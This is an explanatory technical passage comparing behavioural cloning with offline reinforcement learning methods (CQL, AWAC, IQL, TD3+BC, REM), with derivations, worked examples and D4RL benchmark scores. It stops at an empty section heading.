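# Behavioural cloning versus offline reinforcement learning: why imitation is hard to beat, and how conservative methods rely on the logged policy

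## Learning a policy from logged data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program acts, its surroundings change, it receives a number (the reward) that scores what just happened, and it acts again. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward. Usually the program gathers its own experience by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) the algorithm must learn a good way of acting only from a fixed log of past behaviour. Hospitals, for instance, have years of treatment records, but doctors would not let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

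The simplest way to learn from such a log is behavioural cloning (BC), which ignores the rewards and copies the recorded decisions. On several hard benchmarks, offline RL does not comfortably outperform BC, even though it also uses the rewards and aims to improve on the recorded decisions. Researchers disagree about why.

### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds). An action $a$ is what the decision-maker does there, such as the torque on each joint. The decision-maker then receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the record of an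 episode, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

A policy is good if it collects a large return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way, each shrunk according to how far off it lies:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

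Nearly every method uses three further quantities. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ would choose. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is positive when an action is better than the policy's average in that state. Most of the problems discussed below come from the recursion that Q-values satisfy, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the policy's next action.

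The log is a set of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$. The logged policy (the "behaviour policy" in papers) is whoever or whatever chose the actions. It is often a mixture, such as several doctors or one program at different stages of its training.

### Copying the log or improving on it

Cloning treats the log as an ordinary prediction problem, with the state as input and the recorded action as the label. The loss is

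$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i|s_i),$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to the actions in the log. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the same aim as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the logged policy and the learned one. The two versions differ only by a term that training cannot change. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model the minimum is the logged policy itself, bad habits included. If half the doctors in the records prescribed the wrong drug for some condition, a perfect clone prescribes it half the time.

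Filtered cloning is the obvious patch. Rank the trajectories by return, keep the best tenth, say, and clone only those. This uses the rewards once, crudely, and never estimates a Q-function. It works if the log contains complete good runs. It also has a trap in environments with a lot of chance, because a trajectory may owe its high return to luck. (Murphy makes this point about a related family of methods, which ask a model for actions that go with a high return, and it carries over to filtering.)

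Offline RL keeps the full RL objective of finding the policy with the highest expected return, but uses only the log. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the central idea of RL as stating what outcome is desirable instead of prescribing how to behave, whereas cloning prescribes the behaviour. In principle, offline RL can find a policy better than any in the log. Suppose that some trajectories go from A to B and others from B to C, but none goes from A to C. A clone of any single trajectory never makes the whole trip, but a method that estimates the value of being at B can join the two halves, which is called stitching. No method can recover good behaviour that is entirely absent from the log, so this section assumes that the log contains the useful pieces.

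### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed log

Q-learning looks like the right tool. It estimates the Q-function of the best possible policy, for which the recursion reads

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

For each logged transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side, called the target, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it. The squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target is the temporal-difference (TD) loss, and one round of these updates is called a backup. The formula does not depend on which policy chose the action $a$, so in theory the algorithm can learn from any log.

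The maximum in the target causes the difficulty, because it runs over every action available in $s'$, and the log may contain only one or two of them. For the unseen actions, a neural network still outputs guesses extrapolated from other data. Some are too low and some too high, and the maximum selects the high ones. The inflated guess then enters the target for the logged action one step earlier, and from there the target for the step before that. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error after $k$ backups is at most the new error introduced by that backup plus $\gamma$ times the worst error, over next actions, left by the previous one. Training never directly reduces the new error on unseen actions, since no logged example covers them.

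When a program gathers its own data, overestimating an action is harmless or even useful, because the program tries the action, gets a poor reward, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that this correction never happens when the program learns from a fixed log.

For example, suppose a robot moves between two states, A and B. In the log it always takes the action "step", which leads from A to B with reward 0 and from B to A with reward 1. The other action, "jump", never appears in the log. It would make the robot fall and end the episode with reward 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping forever has a discounted return of 4.74 from A and 5.26 from B.

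Suppose Q-learning starts with these correct values for "step", but the network's estimate for "jump" is 20% higher in each state, and this gap persists because the two outputs move together. The maximum then always selects "jump", so each target is the reward plus $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$ times the other state's "step" value.

| Backup | Q(A, step) | Q(B, step) |
|---|---|---|
| Start (correct) | 4.74 | 5.26 |
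| 1 | 5.68 | 6.12 |
| 2 | 6.61 | 7.14 |
| 3 | 7.71 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 8.78 | 9.33 |

At the fifth backup both numbers pass 10, which is more than any policy could earn here even with the maximum reward of 1 at every step. They keep growing without limit because 1.08 is greater than 1. With a 10% overestimate, the values converge, but to about 50, roughly ten times the true value. The policy that acts on these values jumps immediately and falls, while a clone of the same log steps back and forth and earns the full 4.74 or 5.26.

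The problem occurs even without a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when Q-values are stored in a table, an unseen action keeps its initial value throughout training. If the value of jumping from B starts at 8, it is still 8 after a million backups, and it raises the value of stepping from A to 7.2. They also proved that if the maximum is taken only over actions that the log contains, then in a finite, deterministic environment Q-learning matches or beats the logged policy from any state in the log.

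The failure also occurs in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, a Q-learning method for continuous actions, on three logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One log was large and deliberately varied, and one came from an expert. The third was the data another DDPG agent was collecting as it trained, so both agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm. In all three cases, the agent that could not collect its own data did much worse than the one that produced the log. On the expert log, it quickly began choosing non-expert actions and failed to learn. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a closely related method, on expert data from the simulated HalfCheetah robot and got negative returns and enormous Q-values. More data did not help, which rules out ordinary overfitting. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found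 that existing methods also did worse on Atari games than the single policy that generated the log.

Q-learning on a log does not always fail. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) mention a robot-grasping system that learned effective behaviour from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably. But the risk of failure is serious enough that the standard offline methods all have some way of handling unseen actions. Three of the best known are CQL (conservative Q-learning), AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) and IQL (implicit Q-learning).

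### Why a clone's mistakes add up

Behavioural cloning learns only from states that the logged policy visited. A small error can take the cloned policy to a state unlike any of those, where its next action is little better than a guess and takes it further from the logged states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes this as a compounding of errors.

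A cloned policy that errs once in a thousand steps in familiar states, and always recovers, makes 0.1 mistakes on average in an episode of 100 steps and 1 in an episode of 1,000. If its first mistake instead makes every later action wrong, the averages are about 4.9 and 368. The worst case therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon $H$. Levine and colleagues give a bound on the number of mistakes that, with an error rate $\epsilon$, scales as $H^2\epsilon$ for cloning, and as $H\epsilon$ if an expert can also label the states that the learner itself reaches. That labelling needs new data, which a fixed log rules out.

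This is a worst case, and in many tasks the policy can recover from a mistake. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives conditions under which cloning with the logarithmic loss above avoids the dependence on the horizon when the expert is deterministic. A policy trained with offline RL also ends up in states that the log covers poorly, partly by design, since it can only improve on the logged behaviour by acting differently.

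### D4RL and its scores

To compare methods, researchers need shared logs and a way to test the resulting policies. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) supplied both and became the standard benchmark. Each task pairs a log, typically of a million transitions, with a simulator in which the trained policy runs, because judging a policy from the log alone is not yet reliable enough.

The best-known tasks involve three simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Their "random" logs come from an untrained policy, and their "medium" logs from one whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" logs contain everything a policy experienced on its way to the medium level, and "medium-expert" logs mix expert and weaker data in equal parts. Other groups of tasks are harder in different ways. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must cross a maze for a single reward at the goal, and many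 of the logs consist of trips between other places, so the method has to stitch. Adroit uses a robotic hand, and its "human" logs contain just 25 demonstrations per task. The kitchen tasks help separate filtering from stitching, because some trajectories in the "partial" log complete the whole job and none in the "mixed" log do.

Raw returns differ wildly from robot to robot, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

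$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

Random behaviour scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses this scale, lists the two reference returns on HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135.0. Cloning the medium log gave a return of 4,196.4, which is a score of $100 \times 4{,}476.58 / 12{,}415.18 = 36.1$. Scores can exceed 100, and the "expert" differs between tasks. For the walking robots it is a policy trained with SAC, but in AntMaze it is an estimate of the best possible result. An average over all tasks therefore combines scores measured against different kinds of reference.

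Here are some of the scores Fu and colleagues reported, each averaged over three training runs. Offline SAC is the unmodified SAC algorithm trained on the log.

| Log | Cloning | Offline SAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.1 | −4.3 | 44.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 1.6 | 98.7 |
| Adroit pen, cloned | 56.9 | 23.5 | 39.2 |
| Adroit hammer, expert | 125.6 | 25.2 | 86.7 |
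| Kitchen, complete | 33.8 | 15.0 | 43.8 |
| Simulated driving, lane-following | 31.8 | 0.1 | 20.9 |
| AntMaze, medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |

Offline SAC collapses, as the two-state example suggests it would. On AntMaze, cloning scores zero while CQL reaches the goal most of the time, which is the kind of improvement offline RL is meant to provide. Across all 42 logs, CQL usually performs better.

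The other rows are harder to explain. Cloning beat CQL on eight of the 42 logs, and on some others, such as the mixed kitchen data (47.5 for cloning, 51.0 for CQL), the gap is too small to mean much with three runs. The remaining offline methods did worse still. On all three kitchen logs, cloning beat every offline method except CQL. All of these methods use the rewards, yet they quite often did no better than cloning, which ignores them.

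## How CQL, AWAC and IQL pull a policy towards the logged one

The offline methods may achieve these scores partly because each contains something close to cloning, and their equations show how far that is true. CQL, AWAC and IQL all learn a Q-function from the rewards and use the logged actions to constrain the result, though at different points in the computation. Each also has a setting at which the rewards have no effect and the method reduces to cloning.

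A single state with three possible actions illustrates the pull towards the logged policy, $\mu(a|s)$. Suppose $\mu$ takes the actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their Q-values are 0, 1 and 2, so the rarest action is the best. The state's value under $\mu$ is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$, and the advantages are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A perfect clone matches the logged probabilities, while a greedy policy always takes the third action.

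### CQL: a penalty on the Q-values

CQL keeps the policy update of the algorithm it builds on and changes how the Q-function learns. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where both outer averages run over the log, $y$ is the TD target and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term in the bracket, the log-sum-exp, behaves like a smooth maximum. In the example it equals $\log(e^0+e^1+e^2) = 2.41$, a little above the highest Q-value. The second term is the average Q-value of the logged actions, 0.5. The penalty is therefore 1.91. Minimising it pushes down whichever actions have high Q-values and lifts the ones in the log.

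The bracket comes from a lower-bound argument. If training minimises the average Q-value over some distribution of actions alongside the TD loss, then for a large enough $\alpha$ the estimates lie below the true value of every action. This is more pessimistic than necessary, because a lower bound on the policy's average value is enough. Raising the Q-values of the logged actions gives this tighter bound. Kumar and colleagues push down Q-values under the distribution that maximises the penalty plus an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many actions. This maximum is exactly the log-sum-exp.

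"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares predicted with actual returns. On the medium-expert Hopper log, CQL's prediction was 43 too low, and the prediction from a version without the term that raises the Q-values of logged actions was 151 too low. Taking the lowest estimate among 20 Q-functions, a common guard against overestimation, still gave a prediction about 24,000 too high.

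For discrete actions the penalty is also a cloning loss. The softmax turns the Q-values into a policy,

$$\pi_Q(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log \pi_Q(a|s) = \log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a).$$

Averaging the right-hand side over the logged actions gives the CQL penalty, and averaging the left-hand side gives the cross-entropy loss that behavioural cloning minimises. The two are therefore exactly equal, with the Q-values as the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. In the example the softmax probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the cross-entropy is $0.6 \times 2.41 + 0.3 \times 1.41 + 0.1 \times 0.41 = 1.91$, as before.

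If the TD loss has weight zero, CQL is behavioural cloning. The derivative of the penalty with respect to $Q(s,a)$ is $\pi_Q(a|s) - \mu(a|s)$, which is −0.51, −0.06 and 0.57 for the three actions. Gradient descent raises the first Q-value, lowers the third, and stops only when the softmax matches the logged policy. At that point the first action's Q-value is $\log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79$ above the third's, although based on the rewards it should be 2 below. The network's outputs are still called Q-values, but they contain no information about returns.

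Real runs use both terms. To see what happens in between, hold the TD targets at 0, 1 and 2 and find the Q-values that minimise the whole objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi_Q(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

so an action loses value in proportion to how much more often the softmax policy plays it than the log does. Solving numerically gives this table.

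| $\alpha$ | Q-values | Softmax probabilities | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | third |
| 0.1 | 0.08, 0.99, 1.55 | 0.13, 0.32, 0.55 | third |
| 1 | 0.46, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | second |
| 5 | 0.75, 0.34, −0.48 | 0.51, 0.34, 0.15 | first |
| towards infinity | 0.89, 0.19, −0.90 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | first |

At $\alpha = 1$ the best action already has the lowest Q-value. That is a mistake here, because the log contains this third action and its target of 2 is accurate. The penalty depends only on how often an action appears, so it is the same for a rare good action as for an equally rare bad one. The last column matters in practice because Kumar and colleagues build CQL for discrete actions on a Q-learning method, which normally acts greedily. With a very large $\alpha$, CQL therefore always takes the most common logged action, while a clone that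 samples from its probabilities would still take the others 40% of the time.

CQL lowers the value of an action even more if the log never contains it. Suppose the example had a fourth action, with $\mu = 0$ and a network guess of 3. The derivative of the penalty with respect to that action's value would be its softmax probability, which is always positive, and no TD target would counteract it. Training would push the value down until the network's generalisation from neighbouring data stopped it. This is how CQL deals with the inflated guesses that ruin ordinary Q-learning.

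Kumar and colleagues also translate the penalty into a constraint on the policy. In the version where training pushes down the actions of the policy under evaluation, the best policy under CQL's values is the one that maximises its return in a model built from the log, minus $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the average over states of

$$D(\pi,\mu)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

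This quantity is zero for the logged policy. In the example, it is 0.67 for always playing the first action, 2.33 for the second and 9 for the third. The algorithm has no explicit policy constraint, but this penalty works like one. It depends on the logged probabilities, whereas a support constraint depends only on whether the log contains the action.

With continuous actions, the sum in the log-sum-exp becomes an integral, which Kumar and colleagues estimate from ten random actions and ten actions sampled from the current policy. A separate policy network then learns to maximise $Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)$, whose optimum is again the softmax of the Q-values. The pull towards the log therefore reaches the policy through two approximations, and the exact identity with cloning holds only for discrete actions.

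CQL's released code also pulls the policy towards the logged one more directly. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it first trains the policy by imitation alone, a step that is not part of CQL's objective. When they removed this phase together with CQL's other implementation changes, such as a different network architecture and learning rate, scores dropped sharply on many tasks. Because they removed these changes together, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from losing the imitation phase.

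The weight $\alpha$ controls how much of CQL is cloning. Kumar and colleagues tried a fixed value of 5 and an automatic rule that raises $\alpha$ whenever the penalty exceeds a threshold and lowers it towards zero otherwise. The automatic rule worked better on the walking robots and far better on AntMaze. On Atari they fixed $\alpha$ at 0.5 for a log with the first 20% of another agent's experience, at 1 for a 10% sample and at 4 for a 1% sample. Using a larger weight for smaller samples agrees with their theory, in which the $\alpha$ needed for a lower bound falls as the log grows.

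*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* also uses the TD target to pull the policy towards the logged one. Its method keeps CQL's pessimism but computes targets over several steps of the logged trajectories. The Q-function it converges to is closer to the logged policy's value function, which implicitly constrains the learned policy further.

### AWAC: cloning with weights

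AWAC pulls the policy towards the logged one through the policy's loss. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) designed it to train on a log and then keep improving with new experience. Existing methods fitted an explicit model of the logged policy and kept the learned policy close to it. On HalfCheetah, Nair and colleagues found that this model fitted worse as new data arrived, and that such methods improved slowly. AWAC imposes the same kind of constraint without modelling the logged policy.

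The derivation starts from a constrained problem in each state. Find the policy with the highest average advantage whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the logged policy is at most $\epsilon$:

$$\max_\pi \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} \le \epsilon, \quad \sum_a \pi(a|s) = 1.$$

Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the divergence limit and $\nu$ to the condition that probabilities sum to one, then differentiate with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ and set the result to zero:

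$$A(s,a) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a temperature. When it is high, the exponential is close to 1 for every action and the formula returns the logged policy. When it is low, the best action takes over. In the example:

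| Temperature $\lambda$ | Probabilities | Average Q-value | Divergence from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57, 0.31, 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.01, 0.10, 0.90 | 1.89 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

An action with $\mu(a|s) = 0$ keeps probability zero at every temperature, however high its estimated advantage. The largest possible divergence here is $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$, reached by always playing the third action, so at a temperature of 0.1 the constraint has almost no effect.

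The formula describes an ideal policy, and a neural network has to approximate it. AWAC trains the network $\pi_\theta$ to minimise the divergence of $\pi^*$ from $\pi_\theta$, which amounts to maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ over actions drawn from $\pi^*$. Nobody can draw from $\pi^*$ directly. But $\pi^*$ is just $\mu$ times a known factor, so an average over $\pi^*$ equals an average over logged actions with that factor as a weight. This gives the policy loss of AWAC,

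$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{log}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\right].$$

Apart from the exponential weight, this is the cloning objective. An infinite temperature sets every weight to 1 and leaves exactly the cloning loss.

The weights omit the factor $1/Z(s)$. This changes how much each state counts but not the ranking of actions within a state. Nair and colleagues got worse results when they estimated the factor from ten samples. After further practice in the simulator, the version without it opened a door 95% of the time and moved an object to a target 54% of the time, while the version with it never succeeded at either task.

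In AWAC's derivation, the limit $\epsilon$ determines a separate temperature $\lambda$ for each state. In practice, AWAC uses one fixed temperature everywhere, 0.3 for the robotic hands and 1.0 for the walking robots, so the policy moves further from the log in states where the advantages are large. The temperature is in the same units as the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the weights as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. A temperature of 1 can therefore produce near-cloning in one task and an almost greedy policy in another.

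The critic (the Q-function, in methods that also train a policy) learns from the target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the learned policy and may not appear in the log. AWAC has no penalty like CQL's to lower the value of unlogged actions. Its only protection is that the policy learned from logged actions and so tends to choose similar ones.

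### IQL: the same policy step with a different critic

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) trains the critic without ever evaluating it at an action outside the log. SARSA is an easy way to do this, since its target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, uses the logged next action $a'$. But a squared loss fits averages, so SARSA learns the value of the logged policy, including its poor actions. IQL replaces the average with an expectile.

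The $\tau$-expectile of a random quantity $X$ is the number $m$ that minimises the average of

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(X < m)\big|\,(X-m)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(X<m)$ is 1 if $X$ is below $m$ and 0 otherwise. This is a squared error in which outcomes above $m$ get weight $\tau$ and outcomes below it get $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the expectile is the mean. At $\tau = 0.9$, an outcome above $m$ counts nine times as much as one equally far below, so $m$ moves up. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value that $X$ can take. For the Q-values 0, 1 and 2 with logged frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expectiles are 0.50 at $\tau=0.5$, 0.76 at 0.7, 1.17 at 0.9 and 1.86 at 0.99.

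IQL trains a value network $V$ to predict this expectile from logged actions, and a Q-network to predict the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The first loss evaluates the Q-function only at logged state-action pairs. The second uses $V(s')$, which takes no action as input. So an error in the Q-function's estimate for an unseen action cannot enter a target, however large the error is.

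IQL uses a separate value network because, as Kostrikov and colleagues explain, the TD targets also vary by chance, so applying the expectile to them directly would overestimate the value of risky actions. Suppose that an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to one worth −10. Its true value is 0, but the 0.9-expectile of the two outcomes is 8. In IQL, the expectile covers only the choice of action, and the ordinary squared loss for $Q$ averages over the random outcomes.

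Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V$ rises with $\tau$, never exceeds the value of the best logged action, and reaches it in the limit $\tau \to 1$. In that limit IQL becomes Q-learning with the maximum taken only over logged actions, the rule that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had proved safe in finite, deterministic environments. The proof assumes the networks fit their targets exactly. In a real log with continuous states, almost every state appears only once, with a single action. The expectile then compares actions from similar states, so the result depends on which states the network treats as similar.

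"Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning" illustrates the benefit with a small U-shaped maze and a log of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A method that only evaluates the logged policy learned values that fell almost to zero far from the goal, and its policy was poor. With $\tau = 0.95$, IQL's values were close to correct all along the path.

IQL gets its policy from AWAC's weighted cloning step, with the weight $\exp((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda)$ capped at 100. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes the inverse temperature $1/\lambda$ as interpolating between the logged policy and the greedy one. Kostrikov and colleagues set it to 10 for AntMaze, 3 for the walking robots and 0.5 for the kitchen and robotic-hand tasks. At $1/\lambda = 0$, every weight is 1 and IQL is behavioural cloning, whatever the critic has learned.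 Setting $\tau = 0.5$ instead still yields one round of improvement on the logged policy.

The cap on the weights also pulls the policy towards the logged one. At the AntMaze temperature, a weight reaches the cap of 100 when the advantage exceeds 0.46. Actions above that level all get the same weight, so the policy copies them in their logged proportions. If the value of the example state were 0.5, the second and third actions would both reach the cap, and the policy would play the second 75% of the time and the third 25%. With $\tau = 0.9$ the value is 1.17, so the second action's advantage is negative and the policy plays the third 99% of the time. A higher expectile therefore also changes which actions the policy copies.

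At a temperature of 2, the example gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, which are much closer to the log. Kostrikov and colleagues chose this temperature for the kitchen and hand tasks, where they found that most RL methods perform about as well as imitation. On those tasks, IQL scored a total of 277.9 over 11 logs, against 259 for cloning. But the rewards in these tasks have their own scale, so the temperature alone does not show how close IQL came to a clone.

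AWAC and IQL share the policy step, so they differ mainly in the value their critics pass back to the previous state. If a logged transition leads into the example state and we ignore the discount, ordinary Q-learning passes back 2. AWAC at a temperature of 1 passes back 1.06, its own policy's average Q-value, and IQL passes back 0.76 with $\tau = 0.7$ or 1.17 with $\tau = 0.9$. When the unseen fourth action is added with a guessed Q-value of 3, Q-learning passes back 3, while IQL's values do not change. AWAC's ideal policy gives the unseen action no probability, but its network may give it some. If the network gives it 5%, the value passed back rises from 1.06 to 1.16, and the error carries into the next advantage estimates. In the version of CQL for continuous actions, the critic also evaluates actions from the learned policy and relies on the penalty to keep their values low.

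In the benchmark by Kostrikov and colleagues, the six AntMaze scores sum to 378.0 for IQL, 107.7 for AWAC and 100.2 for cloning. The gap between IQL and AWAC suggests that the critic can make a large difference, but the two methods also differ in their settings, so the comparison does not isolate the critic's effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from IQL that offline RL can improve on a log without explicitly maximising over actions that the log does not support.

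### TD3+BC: the cloning term in plain sight

Fujimoto and Gu asked how little one must change in an online algorithm to make it work on a log. They started from TD3, which handles continuous actions with a deterministic policy $\pi(s)$ that outputs one action per state and learns to maximise $Q(s,\pi(s))$. TD3+BC adds a cloning term to that objective and normalises the states. The policy now solves

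$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[w\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big], \qquad w = \frac{c}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}.$$

(Fujimoto and Gu write $\lambda$ for $w$ and $\alpha$ for $c$.) The squared error is equivalent to the usual cloning loss for a policy that draws actions from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\pi(s)$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$. Under that policy, the negative log-probability of a logged action is $(\pi(s)-a)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. At $c = 0$, only the squared error remains and TD3+BC reduces to behavioural cloning.

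The normalisation keeps the two terms comparable. With actions between −1 and 1, the squared error in one dimension is at most 4, but Q-values can be in the hundreds or thousands, depending on the rewards. Dividing by their average size removes most of this dependence, which remains in AWAC because its temperature is fixed. For example, suppose the Q-values average 100 and $Q$ rises by 20 per unit of action around the logged action. With $c = 2.5$, the weight $w$ is $2.5/100 = 0.025$, and the policy settles $0.025 \times 20/2 = 0.25$ units from the logged action.

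Fujimoto and Gu used $c = 2.5$ throughout. Values of 2 and 3 performed about equally, but scores on some tasks fell at 1, which is closer to cloning, and at 4, which is closer to plain RL. Removing the cloning term ruined performance except on some of the random logs. The critic is the same as TD3's and, like AWAC's, evaluates next actions chosen by the learned policy, so the cloning term has to protect the Q-function as well as the policy.

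AWAC and IQL only reweight logged actions, while TD3+BC follows the slope of $Q$ at whatever action the policy currently outputs. TD3+BC can therefore reach an action slightly better than any in the log, or an unseen one whose value the network has overestimated. Its squared-error term also pulls the policy towards the average logged action, which can be a bad one. If half the logged drivers steered hard left around an obstacle and half steered hard right, the average is to drive straight at it.

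TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3 on 15 logs from the walking robots, compared with 764.3 for CQL and 595.3 for cloning. It trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a de facto standard baseline and adds several design choices from later work to create ReBRAC.

### REM: a method with no pull

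Random ensemble mixture (REM) shows what a method looks like without any such term. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-network 200 separate output heads, each with its own estimate of every action's value. For each batch of data, REM draws 200 random weights that sum to one, mixes the heads with them, and applies the ordinary TD loss to the mixture:

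$$\Big(\sum_k w_k Q_k(s,a)\Big) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_k w_k Q'_k(s',a').$$

Training shrinks this difference, and the $Q'_k$ are a periodically updated copy of the heads. If all the heads were correct, every mixture would be correct too, so each new set of weights imposes another condition on the network. To choose actions, REM averages the heads equally. The maximum is still over all actions, and the loss doesn't use the logged frequencies. In the example, REM always plays the third action. Averaging only helps when the heads make different mistakes, so if they agree on a value of 3 for the unseen fourth action, REM plays that instead.

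This worked on a very large log. For each of 60 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues stored everything that five DQN agents (standard deep Q-learners) experienced while learning, which came to 50 million transitions per agent. On a scale where a random player scores 0% and a fully trained DQN scores 100%, REM trained on the log alone reached a median of 123.8% and beat the fully trained DQN on 49 games. The original form of DQN, also trained on the log alone, reached 83.4%.

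Such a log covers bad, middling and good play in similar situations, so few of a game's possible actions (at most 18) are unseen. With less data, the lack of a pull towards the logged policy hurts performance more. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL and REM on five of the games with 1% of the samples. CQL scored higher on all five, with 14,012 points to REM's 343 on Q*bert. With 10% of the samples, REM scored higher only on Seaquest.

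Kurenkov, Tarasov and colleagues (2023) implement REM alongside cloning, CQL, AWAC and IQL in *Katakomba*, a set of tools and logs for the dungeon game NetHack. REM is a useful control because it learns from the rewards with no term that ties it to the logged actions.

| Method | Where the pull enters | What sets its strength | Cloning limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Loss of the Q-function | Penalty weight $\alpha$, fixed or set by a threshold | TD weight zero; exact for discrete actions if the policy is the softmax of $Q$ |
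| AWAC | Policy loss, and through the policy the critic's targets | Temperature $\lambda$ | $\lambda \to \infty$ |
| IQL | Policy loss; the critic uses only logged actions | Inverse temperature $1/\lambda$ and the cap on weights | $1/\lambda = 0$, for any $\tau$ |
| TD3+BC | Squared error in the policy objective, and through the policy the critic's targets | Constant $c$ | $c = 0$ |
| REM | Nowhere | Nothing | None |

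## What staying close to the logged policy can mean

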